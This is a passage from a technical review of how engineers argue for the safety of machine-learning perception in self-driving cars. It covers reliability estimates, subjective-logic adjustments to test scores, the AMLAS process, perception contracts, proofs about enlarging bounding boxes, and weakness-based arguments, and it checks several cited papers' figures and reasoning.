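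The second step estimates how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over every data point and adds the humps together, so the total is high where the data are dense. Multiplying the total height at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives the cell's probability. This works only if the data follow the operational profile, but according to the paper, developers usually collect more balanced training data.

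The model then assigns each cell a misclassification rate. If the labelled data in a cell agree, the cell takes their label, and the rate is the share of random points in the cell that the network classifies differently. If the labels conflict, the rate is 1, the most pessimistic value. If the cell is empty, its label comes from a majority vote among the network's own answers there.

The last step combines the cells:

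**λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells**

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the misclassification rate in that cell. The sum weights each cell's misclassification rate by how often inputs fall in that cell, as in the low-sun example, but over thousands of cells instead of two conditions. Each estimate has a variance, and the model adds up these variances to obtain an upper bound on λ.

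Dong and colleagues report results for the Siemens challenge and two further sets of artificial points:

| Data set | Ordinary test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate λ | Upper bound on λ (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

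In the Siemens challenge, λ is higher than the plain average because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The operational profile should provide this correction.

But λ is below the ordinary test error in all three rows, and almost ten times lower in the second. The paper attributes this to the networks' robustness, which makes errors within cells rare. However, if the test points follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error already estimates λ without any cells, and the two figures should agree apart from sampling error. The majority vote may explain part of the gap. When a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote assigns that cell the wrong label, so the model counts no errors there. The paper acknowledges that voting is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly.

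The upper bounds are also surprisingly close to the estimates. For the Siemens challenge, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give a bound of about 0.88%, not the published 0.49%. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

The calculation also treats errors in different cells as independent. Each hump in the density estimate has a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so a mistake in the estimate shifts the values for many neighbouring cells in the same direction. The true uncertainty could be much larger than the calculated one. The paper concedes that independence is hard to justify in practice, but defends it as a common simplification in models of this type.

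### Too many cells

At 0.04 seconds per cell, testing 62,500 cells takes about 42 minutes. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Even if engineers split each value's range only in two, the number of cells would have more than 59,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe an image with a few numbers and to rebuild an approximate image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, draw k of the collected images at random, and test the region of pixel values around each rebuilt image. The estimate becomes a weighted average:

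**λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the k sampled regions**

where wᵢ is the estimated probability attached to region i. At 6.74 seconds per region, 10,000 regions of CIFAR-10 would take about 19 hours.

This makes the calculation feasible, but every region now surrounds an already collected image, so the estimate excludes kinds of input that are missing from the data. The bound also ignores errors in the estimated profile and in the local misclassification rates, on the assumption that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty.

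The image experiments show that a measured failure rate depends heavily on which inputs are tested within each region. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, lowered λ but nearly doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%. The two measures therefore rank the networks in opposite orders. λ counts errors on images with random pixel changes spread evenly over each region, but images from an outdoor camera vary in other ways, such as in lighting. A safety case that uses λ has to justify the even spread for its own application.

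The paper also applies the model to two robots. One is a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of its detector. The other is a physical ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and classifying objects, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and according to the estimates this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness. Both studies assess only classification. They don't assess whether the detector locates objects accurately, detects them in time and tracks them, all of which affect whether a vehicle hits something.

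Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a dependable way to learn the profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data, to find the true labels of inputs that no person has labelled, or to sample small regions without bias on a limited budget. They expect some of this to be easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving. They also doubt that any existing model achieves the same rigour as theirs with weaker assumptions.

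### Doubts about the test itself

Another approach starts with an ordinary test score and adjusts it for doubts about the evidence. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, do this with subjective logic, which describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief b is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief d is the weight against it, and uncertainty u is the weight not yet committed either way. After r passes and s failures, the usual values are

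**b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)**

Eight passes in 10 tests and 8,000 in 10,000 are both 80%, but u is 0.17 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second. The expected pass rate is b + a·u, where a is the base rate, the pass rate assumed without any evidence, often 0.5. The three numbers also determine a probability distribution for the true pass rate, from which engineers can calculate an interval.

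An operation called trust discounting includes doubts about the evidence. If t is the belief that the evidence is sound, then

**b′ = t · b, d′ = t · d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′**

Doubt about the evidence moves weight from both belief and disbelief to uncertainty, which widens the interval. Several sources of doubt can be applied in turn.

Herd and Burton estimated a lower limit on the recall of a network that found 470 of 480 construction signs in a German traffic-sign benchmark, a measured recall of 98%. Allowing for the small number of signs, the limit was 95.6%. It fell to 94% when they also accounted for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match how often it is right. Finally, they accounted for how many combinations of light, weather and road conditions the data covered. The limit fell to 91% assuming 99% coverage, and to 70% assuming 90% coverage.

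The paper describes 95.6% as the lower end of a 95% interval, but that figure matches a 99% interval. A 95% interval for the same counts would start at 96.2%. The calibration step is also hard to justify. Recall compares the network's answers with the labels, so 470 out of 480 is the correct count even if the network is badly overconfident.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective logic to judge how confidently such evidence shows that a component meets a safety requirement. The following invented example applies the idea to doubts that bear more directly on the count. Suppose a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. If sampling error were the only concern, the 95% interval would run from 99.43% to 99.57% and the component would easily meet its target. But suppose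 a check of 1,000 labels also finds 3 wrong, and the supplier of the data rates them as 99.5% representative. The label check gives a belief of 997/1,002, or about 0.995, that a label is right, and the supplier's figure can serve directly as the belief that the data are representative. Discounting for both lowers the belief b from 0.995 to 0.985 and raises the uncertainty u from 0.00005 to 0.010. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall is then 99.0%, but the lower end of the 95% interval is about 97.2%, which is below the target, so the test no longer demonstrates that the component meets the requirement.

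The adjustment lowers the estimate by 0.5 percentage points, about seven times the sampling error of ±0.07 points. Running a hundred times as many tests from the same source would reduce the sampling error to less than 0.01 points but would not reduce the other uncertainties. Checking more labels would be a better use of effort. With 3 errors in 1,000 labels, the true label error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.87%, but with 30 errors in 10,000, that limit would drop to about 0.43%.

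### A separate argument for confidence

Figures for label quality and representativeness need reasons to support them. Burton and colleagues put those reasons in a confidence argument, separate from the safety argument. The safety argument links claims to evidence, and the confidence argument gives a reviewer reasons to accept those links. Burton and colleagues mark six points in the safety case that need such reasons. Two are whether the assumptions about the wider system's surroundings are valid and whether the component's requirements are strict enough for the whole system. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

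The confidence argument for test evidence has to show that the test can reveal the relevant faults and that the measured quantity relates to fulfilment of the safety contract. It also has to show that the sample represents the input domain and that the results extend to inputs outside the sample, including unknown triggering conditions. Burton and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set can establish all this alone. Test data are likely to share the biases of the training data, and a sample with the right overall distribution may still lack rare, critical cases.

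They illustrate the point with a requirement that a network detect partly hidden pedestrians, such as someone behind a baby stroller. The usual evidence would be a test set that includes some partly hidden people. To see whether that is enough, they trained a network on CityPersons, a set of street images, and examined its feature maps, the internal outputs that respond to particular patterns. They covered the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected in 383 images from Munich and compared the network's responses before and after.

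Ten feature maps responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible and in 5% to 25% when it was covered. The network had therefore learned features specific to the lower body, so a test set in which strollers hide legs tests different features from one in which parked cars hide torsos. Counting missed pedestrians would not reveal this. The experiment doesn't measure how many more people the network misses when their legs are hidden, so it provides no failure rate, but it does give engineers a reason to vary which parts of the body are hidden in the test set.

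### Where numbers give way to judgement

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* ranks such doubts on a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The third column shows how the scale applies to the test of 40,000 cases.

| Level | What is uncertain | In the example | How engineers can treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes that vary by chance | Similar inputs sometimes pass and sometimes fail | Variance |
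| 2 | A probability estimated from evidence | The true recall, given 39,800 passes | Confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Wrong labels, and the supplier's figure for representativeness | Checks of the data, subjective probabilities |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure behind the evidence | Whether the supplier considered the right conditions when judging representativeness | Ranking and expert judgement |

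Uncertainty at each level can be mild, which allows a precise judgement, severe, which allows only a partial one, or so great that there is too little information for any judgement. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is no more than mild at all four levels. More testing mainly reduces uncertainty at level 2, but the gap between the estimated and operational failure rates is particularly sensitive to uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. Checking 1,000 labels quantifies part of the uncertainty at level 3, but conditions that nobody thought to list can't be counted in a similar way.

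One can object that subjective logic only expresses opinions as numbers. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges that methods for quantifying confidence depend on subjective judgement, and Herd and Burton describe their result as "subjective trust" that still needs to be compared with real statistical uncertainty.

The choice of base rate affects the figures, and no test result determines which base rate is right. In the example of 40,000 tests, the expected recall is 98.5% with a base rate of 0 and 99.5% with a base rate of 1. The choice can even change the verdict, because a base rate of 1 puts the lower limit at about 98.2%, just above the target. But a base rate of 1 is hard to defend because it counts all the doubtful evidence as passes.

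Leaving out the adjustments would also involve judgement, because the plain interval of 99.43% to 99.57% assumes perfect labels and a perfectly representative sample. The label check showed that the labels contain errors.

Engineers who distrust degrees of belief can calculate a worst case instead. Suppose that every wrong label hides a miss, that label errors are as common as the check plausibly allows (0.87%), and that the supplier's figure means the data represent 99.5% of real use. Suppose also that the component fails in all other use. The 200 failures recorded in 40,000 test cases then become about 550, and recall is 98.1%, just above the target before any allowance for sampling error. If the data represented only 99.0% of real use, recall would be 97.6% and the component would miss its target, so the result depends on half a percentage point in a figure that the developers took from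 their supplier.

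## Evidence from requirements and proofs: functional arguments

A failure rate depends on what engineers count as a failure. In a functional argument, they decide this by working back from the harm that the whole system could do. They then argue that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. Engineers allocate a requirement on the vehicle by dividing it among the vehicle's parts. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), they find each component's share by analysing how it could contribute to a hazard.

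In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues stress that the claim concerns the requirements that came out of the hazard analysis, not the model's performance as such. The tests therefore have to show that the model meets those particular requirements, not just that it performs well in general.

### The pedestrian crossing

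In Gauerhof and colleagues' crossing example, the hazard is that a self-driving car fails to stop for someone on a crossing. The operational design domain (ODD) covers British roads in daylight and variable weather, and Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people cross only at the crossing. A camera behind the windscreen takes 30 images per second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The paper uses these facts to derive requirements for the detector and then for its data.

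| Applies to | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | The hazard |
| Detector | At 50 metres, identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it | Distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| Detector | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 frames | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Detector | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | Judged a sufficient safety margin |
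| Detector | Do all this in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode |
| Detector | Do all this despite defined faults, such as a scratched lens | Wear is unavoidable |
| Data | Draw each label so that it contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary | A label that cuts off an arm could hide a position error above 50 cm |

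Because the paper gives its reasons, a reviewer can check the numbers. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h every second, so a car at 60 km/h needs three seconds to stop, and they put the stopping distance at about 50 metres. But the car would travel 50 metres in three seconds without slowing down, and with steady braking it would stop in 25. The discrepancy is on the safe side because it leaves another 25 metres, or a second and a half at 60 km/h, for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake. If the paper had underestimated the distance instead, a detector could have met every requirement in the table and the car would still have stopped too late.

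The one-in-five rule is ambiguous. If it limits the average, the detector may miss 20% of all frames, including several in a row. If it applies to any five consecutive frames, even a detector that misses 10% of frames at random will break it in about 8% of such groups. The reason given for the rule fits the stricter reading, because the next component ignores only single-frame changes.

Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos, and checked both the videos and the detector against the requirements. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe and lack some British types of crossing. They show no people with disabilities, nobody running, nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, and no fog, although the ODD includes fog. In most images the pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues declare only two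 of the 14 data requirements satisfied, those on image format and camera position.

The detector did poorly on the pedestrians who matter most for the requirement. The paper reports a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings that allow more or fewer false alarms. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, 8% for fully visible ones between 100 and 200 pixels, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees (an assumption made here for illustration), an adult 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall. The requirement therefore concerns the smallest pedestrians, for whom the overall figure of 29% is too favourable. The researchers could not test the one-in-five rule because they had no processing pipeline to produce the evidence.

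### AMLAS

Several of the same researchers developed this approach into AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues describe its current six-stage form and illustrate it with a stop-sign detector.

| Stage | What engineers have to show | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the component, and in what environment | Detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in under 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
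| 2. Requirements | That requirements written for the model preserve the intent of those from stage 1 | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that Britain does not use, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training method suits the requirements | Choose among candidate models by weighing missed signs against false ones |
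| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data its developers have never seen | Add images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets them in the finished system | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

Engineers often have to go back a stage. If verification shows that the detector fails in thick fog, for example, they may have to rewrite a requirement or collect more data.

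Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of the component. The first pattern starts from the claim that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. It then splits the argument into one part about development and one about deployment. Patterns save work, and an unfilled blank makes a missing step easy to see, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

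The pattern for stage 2 requires that the model satisfy its requirements and that those requirements be a valid translation of what the system needs. Without the second condition, a team could write requirements that its model already meets. Engineers can check the translation by asking domain experts or running simulations. For the crossing, they could simulate a detector that misses exactly one frame in five and misplaces everyone by 50 cm, and see whether the car still stops.

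AMLAS also divides the model's requirements into performance and robustness. Performance requirements set a threshold, usually with more than one metric, because missed signs and false detections do different harm. Robustness requirements state the range of conditions over which the model must meet that threshold. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. The data are supposed to cover every combination that can occur, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes difficult as the number of features grows.

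The verification data in stage 5 include a disproportionate number of hard cases to help find conditions in which the model breaks its requirements. Engineers therefore cannot use a score on these data as a failure rate in a performance-level argument unless they reweight the results by how common each condition is.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied AMLAS and related methods to components such as the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo driving software. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS because its evidence is costly to produce, most of its steps are manual, and it focuses on the period before deployment. The last criticism is only partly fair to the current version, in which stage 6 includes monitoring the component in use and revising the hazard analysis when new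 hazards appear. However, Paterson and colleagues list monitoring as an open question, along with how to define precise metrics for safety requirements.

### From requirements to test scores

Functional arguments of this kind often end in a test score, which may be weak evidence that the requirement is met. In the stop-sign example, the score is mean average precision. For a single class of object, it summarises what share of the objects a detector finds and what share of its detections are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough.

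A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 without meeting the requirement from stage 1, because it can score well on average and still never find a particular sign, as with the No Entry signs on taxiways. If a detector finds 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, its average precision can be 0.95, but stage 1 requires it to find any given stop sign in 95% of frames.

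To link the score to the position requirement, Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a box whose overlap is too small for the score also breaks the limit of 1.2 metres. Safety depends on the converse, that every error of more than 1.2 metres makes the overlap too small. The converse may well be false, because a box can fit the sign perfectly in the image while the system misjudges the sign's distance.

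These problems can be found only by comparing the score with a requirement. The requirement specifies which objects matter, at what distance and for how many frames, so it also shows when an old score no longer applies. If the manufacturer of the car in the crossing example raised its top speed in town from 60 to 80 km/h, the braking distance would grow from 25 to 44 metres. The detector would have to recognise pedestrians from farther away, when they occupy fewer pixels, and a test at the old distance would no longer support the claim, even though the network had not changed.

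### Perception contracts

Tests cover only a sample of inputs, so AMLAS also allows mathematical proof as evidence in stage 5. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that uses a mathematical model of fog with adjustable strength. For each image in the verification set, it can prove that fog below a certain strength does not change the network's output. The result covers only those images and that model of fog, and such proofs still do not scale to many industrial networks.

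A perception contract avoids this limit because it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. It suits systems like the one in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), where a learned detector passes its results to a braking controller with fixed logic. Engineers have equations for the controller and the vehicle, so they can prove how these behave for a given reading. They also need a bound on how wrong the network's readings can be.

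Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define the contract as follows. Let x be the true state of the car, such as its distance from the car ahead, and let e be the environment, such as the weather. The perception module h produces a reading h(x, e), the controller g turns the reading into a command, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states in which the car should remain. The contract M assigns to each true state a whole set of readings, and it has to fulfil two conditions:

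**Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x), for every x in R and every environment e covered**

**Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R, for every x in R and every reading y in M(x)**

M(x) contains every reading that the module could produce in state x, and every reading in M(x) leads to a command that keeps the car safe. The proof then proceeds one step at a time. If the car is in R, the reading is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness, and the same reasoning applies to that state.

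A useful contract allows a range of readings that is wide enough for the network to meet, but narrow enough for engineers to prove that the controller responds safely to every value in it. Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away and the contract allows readings from 27 to 33 metres. Widening the range to between 10 and 60 metres would make it easier for the network to conform, but a reading of 60 might make the car accelerate, and the proof would fail.

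Engineers can prove the correctness condition, but they usually have to test conformance. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimate conformance by sampling states and environments and counting how often the reading falls inside the contract. They bound the sampling error with a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. They would need about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured value.

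Even very high conformance does not satisfy the proof's assumption. If 99.9% of readings conform and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 consecutive readings all conform is only 37%. A single bad reading need not cause an accident, so the risk of an accident may be far lower than the remaining 63%, but the proof no longer establishes that. The 99.9% figure also depends on how the engineers sampled the environments, as in any performance-level argument.

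Li and colleagues instead used the method to find the conditions under which a system is safe. Their algorithm narrows the range of environments and starting positions until it proves that the requirement holds or finds a counterexample. They applied it to a vision-based system that lands an aircraft and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. For both, it identified conditions under which the requirement holds, and for the landing system it also found conditions that can violate it, such as a low sun. The ODD can then follow from the proof, whereas in the crossing example it had to be assumed.

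### Correcting readings on the road

The true state x is unknown while the car is driving, so the car cannot check a reading against M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For a reading y, they compute the set of all states that could have produced it. The system selects the most dangerous of these states and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce there. If a camera in fog reports a gap of 40 metres, and the true gap could be anything from 32 to 45 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 32 metres.

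They tested this in a driving simulator with a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. When two neural networks located the lane and the vehicle ahead, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and kept the original nine safe. In the corrected scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it was not staying safe by driving very slowly or stopping.

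The 12 remaining failures are consistent with the theorem because, according to Miao and colleagues, conformance did not hold in these scenarios: the true state at some point lay outside the set that the system had computed. They had trained another neural network to produce the sets, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving, and on new data the sets contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures, while another had none, plausibly because different controllers steer the car into different states, some of which the training examples covered badly. If so, engineers have to check conformance again whenever they change the controller, even if the perception networks stay the same.

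The theorem also assumes that a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for distance, since braking that is hard enough for a car 32 metres ahead also works for one 45 metres ahead. It is harder to accept for steering, because a turn that keeps a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving it can take a car near the right edge out of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their measure of danger by trial and error, so their results support this assumption without proving it.

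*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) accounts for possible error in its guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a network's single answer with a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. The system may take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. The case study is a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Raising the chosen probability makes the sets larger and leaves fewer permitted actions.

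A contract can also stop being justified when the environment changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when images differ from those used to build the contract. Their method first models the system with a range for each probability instead of a single number, and proves a minimum probability of safe behaviour for every system within those ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the system there falls within them. The result combines this confidence with the proven minimum, for instance 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time. If the new environment differs too much, the confidence drops but the proof remains valid. The evidence so far comes from an artificial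 route-following task and a simple simulated car on a hill.

### Enlarging the boxes

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) applies proof to one weakness, a detector that finds a pedestrian but draws the box in slightly the wrong place. The usual measure of how well a box fits is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A box that leaves out a fifth of the pedestrian has an IoU of 0.8, while a box that contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as wide as necessary has an IoU of 0.5. If the car treats everything outside the box as free road, the first box is the dangerous one despite its higher score.

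Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one. They add a post-processor, a small program that enlarges every predicted box before the path-planning software receives it. To choose the amount, they measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to contain the labelled box. In their example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, and the post-processor applies these to every box.

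Their first safety argument had two supporting claims. The training data faithfully represent the ODD, and the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in the training data. It seems to follow that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road. When the researchers translated the argument into logic for PVS, a program for building and checking proofs, the conclusion did not follow. They had to add two more claims:

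| Claim | Content | In the first version? |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Whatever holds for the network on the training images also holds throughout the ODD | Yes |
| E2 | On the training images, every enlarged box covers the label | Yes |
| E3 | On the training images, every label covers the actual pedestrian | No |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C | No |
| Conclusion | Throughout the ODD, every enlarged box covers the actual pedestrian | |

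E4 is a fact of geometry that human readers assume without noticing. E3 is an empirical claim that can be false, because annotators do cut off arms and legs. If engineers calculate confidence in a safety case that omits E3, a standard rule for combining evidence could turn certainty about E1 and E2 into complete certainty about the conclusion, although the conclusion does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues infer that such a calculation gives at most an upper limit on confidence until somebody has checked the logic.

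The proof is valid, but it relies mostly on E1, which Cheng and colleagues call extremely strong and say they chose to keep the example simple. Read literally, E1 covers every definable property, including that of being a training image, so it can be true only if every image in the ODD is already in the training set. The exercise therefore shows that the steps of the argument fit together, but not that any real detector is safe. The researchers name a weaker, measurable replacement for E1 as future work.

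Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, remove the dependence on training data from the choice of factor. They assume that the IoU never falls below some value α and calculate the enlargement needed in the worst case. This occurs when the predicted box has the right height, lines up with one side of the true box and covers only a share α of its width. If the true width is 1, the centre of the predicted box is α/2 from the shared side and 1 − α/2 from the opposite side. The half-width has to grow from α/2 to 1 − α/2, which gives

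**k = (2 − α) / α**

The paper proves that this factor is enough for every possible position of the two boxes. It also compares the factor with measurements on simulated street images, here for the widths of cars:

| Minimum IoU (α) | Proved factor | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
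| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The guarantee requires much larger boxes when the detector is imprecise. With a factor of 3, a correctly drawn box around a parked car 1.8 metres wide would extend another 1.8 metres on each side, leaving no room to pass on many streets. Path-planning software usually keeps some distance from obstacles, which reduces the enlargement needed, but a margin of 50 cm on each side lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87. At a minimum IoU of 0.9, a margin of 82 cm makes the post-processor unnecessary. Better training therefore still matters, because a more precise detector lets the car drive safely without obstructing traffic.

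Enlargement can also conflict with other requirements. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) found that enlarging a model's boxes by a single pixel lowered mean average precision by about 4%, and by about 8% for small objects. A team that had to reach 0.90 might therefore reject the safer boxes. The first version of AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, includes an example requirement that no box be more than 10% larger than necessary. The crossing study applied this limit to the labels in the data, where it helps keep measurements accurate. If the limit were applied to the boxes that reach the path-planning software, it would rule out Cheng and colleagues' safety measure.

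Schuster and colleagues' proof still assumes that the IoU never falls below α, and only tests can support that assumption. It also doesn't cover pedestrians whom the detector misses completely, since there is no box to enlarge.

### What the specification leaves out

The most serious objection to functional arguments is that a proof covers only what engineers have specified, and no specification they can write captures all the behaviour people want from a car. Safety engineers call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. It exists for all software but is especially wide for learned components, which have no full specification.

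The crossing example contains such a gap. The detector only has to find people within a metre of the crossing, on the assumption that anyone further away will not cross before the car arrives. But a child five metres from the crossing might run towards it at 3 metres per second while the car is 50 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h. By the time the child is within a metre of the crossing, the car is 28 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds to detect the child and begin braking. A detector that ignored the child until then would still meet the requirement.

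Miao and colleagues' proof has a similar limit. Its unsafe states are only those in which the car leaves its lane or hits the vehicle ahead. If the corrected system brakes hard for a danger that isn't there and a lorry hits the car from behind, the theorem still holds because the car never left R.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make this step explicit in their templates for safety arguments. To replace the claim that a system has some property, such as safety, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, engineers need a separate claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The first AMLAS pattern assumes part of this, namely that the safety process for the whole system has identified the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence to the safety case of the whole system. This division of work is sensible, but an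 AMLAS argument can therefore be complete and correct while the requirements at the top are wrong.

Defenders of proof can reply that safety may require proving only a narrow property. A proof that one car will keep its distance from another does not need a definition, in pixels, of what a car looks like. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes this point about its own method, whose safety proof needs a bound on the error in the perceived state but no model of how the network turns images into estimates. Perception contracts similarly compare a reading with the true distance, which engineers can take from a simulator or measure with a separate instrument.

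The reply is convincing for quantities such as distance, speed and position in a lane, where errors are numerical and engineers can calculate from the braking distance how large they may be. It helps less with deciding whether something is a pedestrian. Missing a person is not a small deviation from detecting one, and to count misses somebody still has to decide whether a child on a scooter or a worker in a manhole belongs in the category.

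A narrow property also has to hold over a wide range of conditions. Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to name the environmental factors that matter, such as fog and rain, and their guarantee covers only those factors. The state also has to include everything that could cause harm. A contract about the distance to the vehicle ahead has no variable for a ladder falling off that vehicle's roof, so the car behind could satisfy the contract at every moment and still hit the ladder.

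## Evidence from the analysis of weaknesses: insufficiency-based arguments

An insufficiency-based argument starts from a list of ways the component goes wrong, rather than from a list of things it must do, as a functional argument does. The claim is that engineers have identified these weaknesses and their causes, and have reduced or contained each one until the remaining risk is acceptable. A contained weakness still causes errors, but another part of the vehicle keeps them from doing harm.

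Engineers can often show that a particular measure works, but it is much harder to show that the list of weaknesses is complete enough and that the remaining risk is small enough.

### From root causes to safety concerns

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function*, built an early safety case of this kind for a pedestrian detector. It addresses three root causes of unintended behaviour. The first is underspecification, where the requirements or the data leave out something the detector will meet. The second is the semantic gap that also limits functional arguments. The third is a deductive gap, where a conclusion doesn't follow from the information behind it, for example if a system infers that someone will wait at the kerb because people standing there usually do.

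Conventional software can also have all of these problems. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) starts instead from four weaknesses of neural networks. The examples in the table are invented.

| Weakness | Example in a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Nobody can tell from the network's parameters why it missed somebody |
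| Simple performance problems | It misses too many people in an ordinary test |
| Wrong internal logic | It recognises people by the pavement under their feet and misses them on the road |
| Instability | A little camera noise makes a pedestrian disappear |

Schwalbe and colleagues break these weaknesses down into safety requirements and argue that a safety case needs diverse evidence. The pavement example shows why, since such a detector can score well in an ordinary test, like the system that recognised bears by the snow behind them. Engineers may find the problem only by examining what the network responds to.

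Unlike the other three weaknesses, opacity causes no errors itself. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe it as an obstacle to validation rather than a direct hazard. If an engineer can't find out why a detector missed a pedestrian, they can't be sure that retraining has removed the cause.

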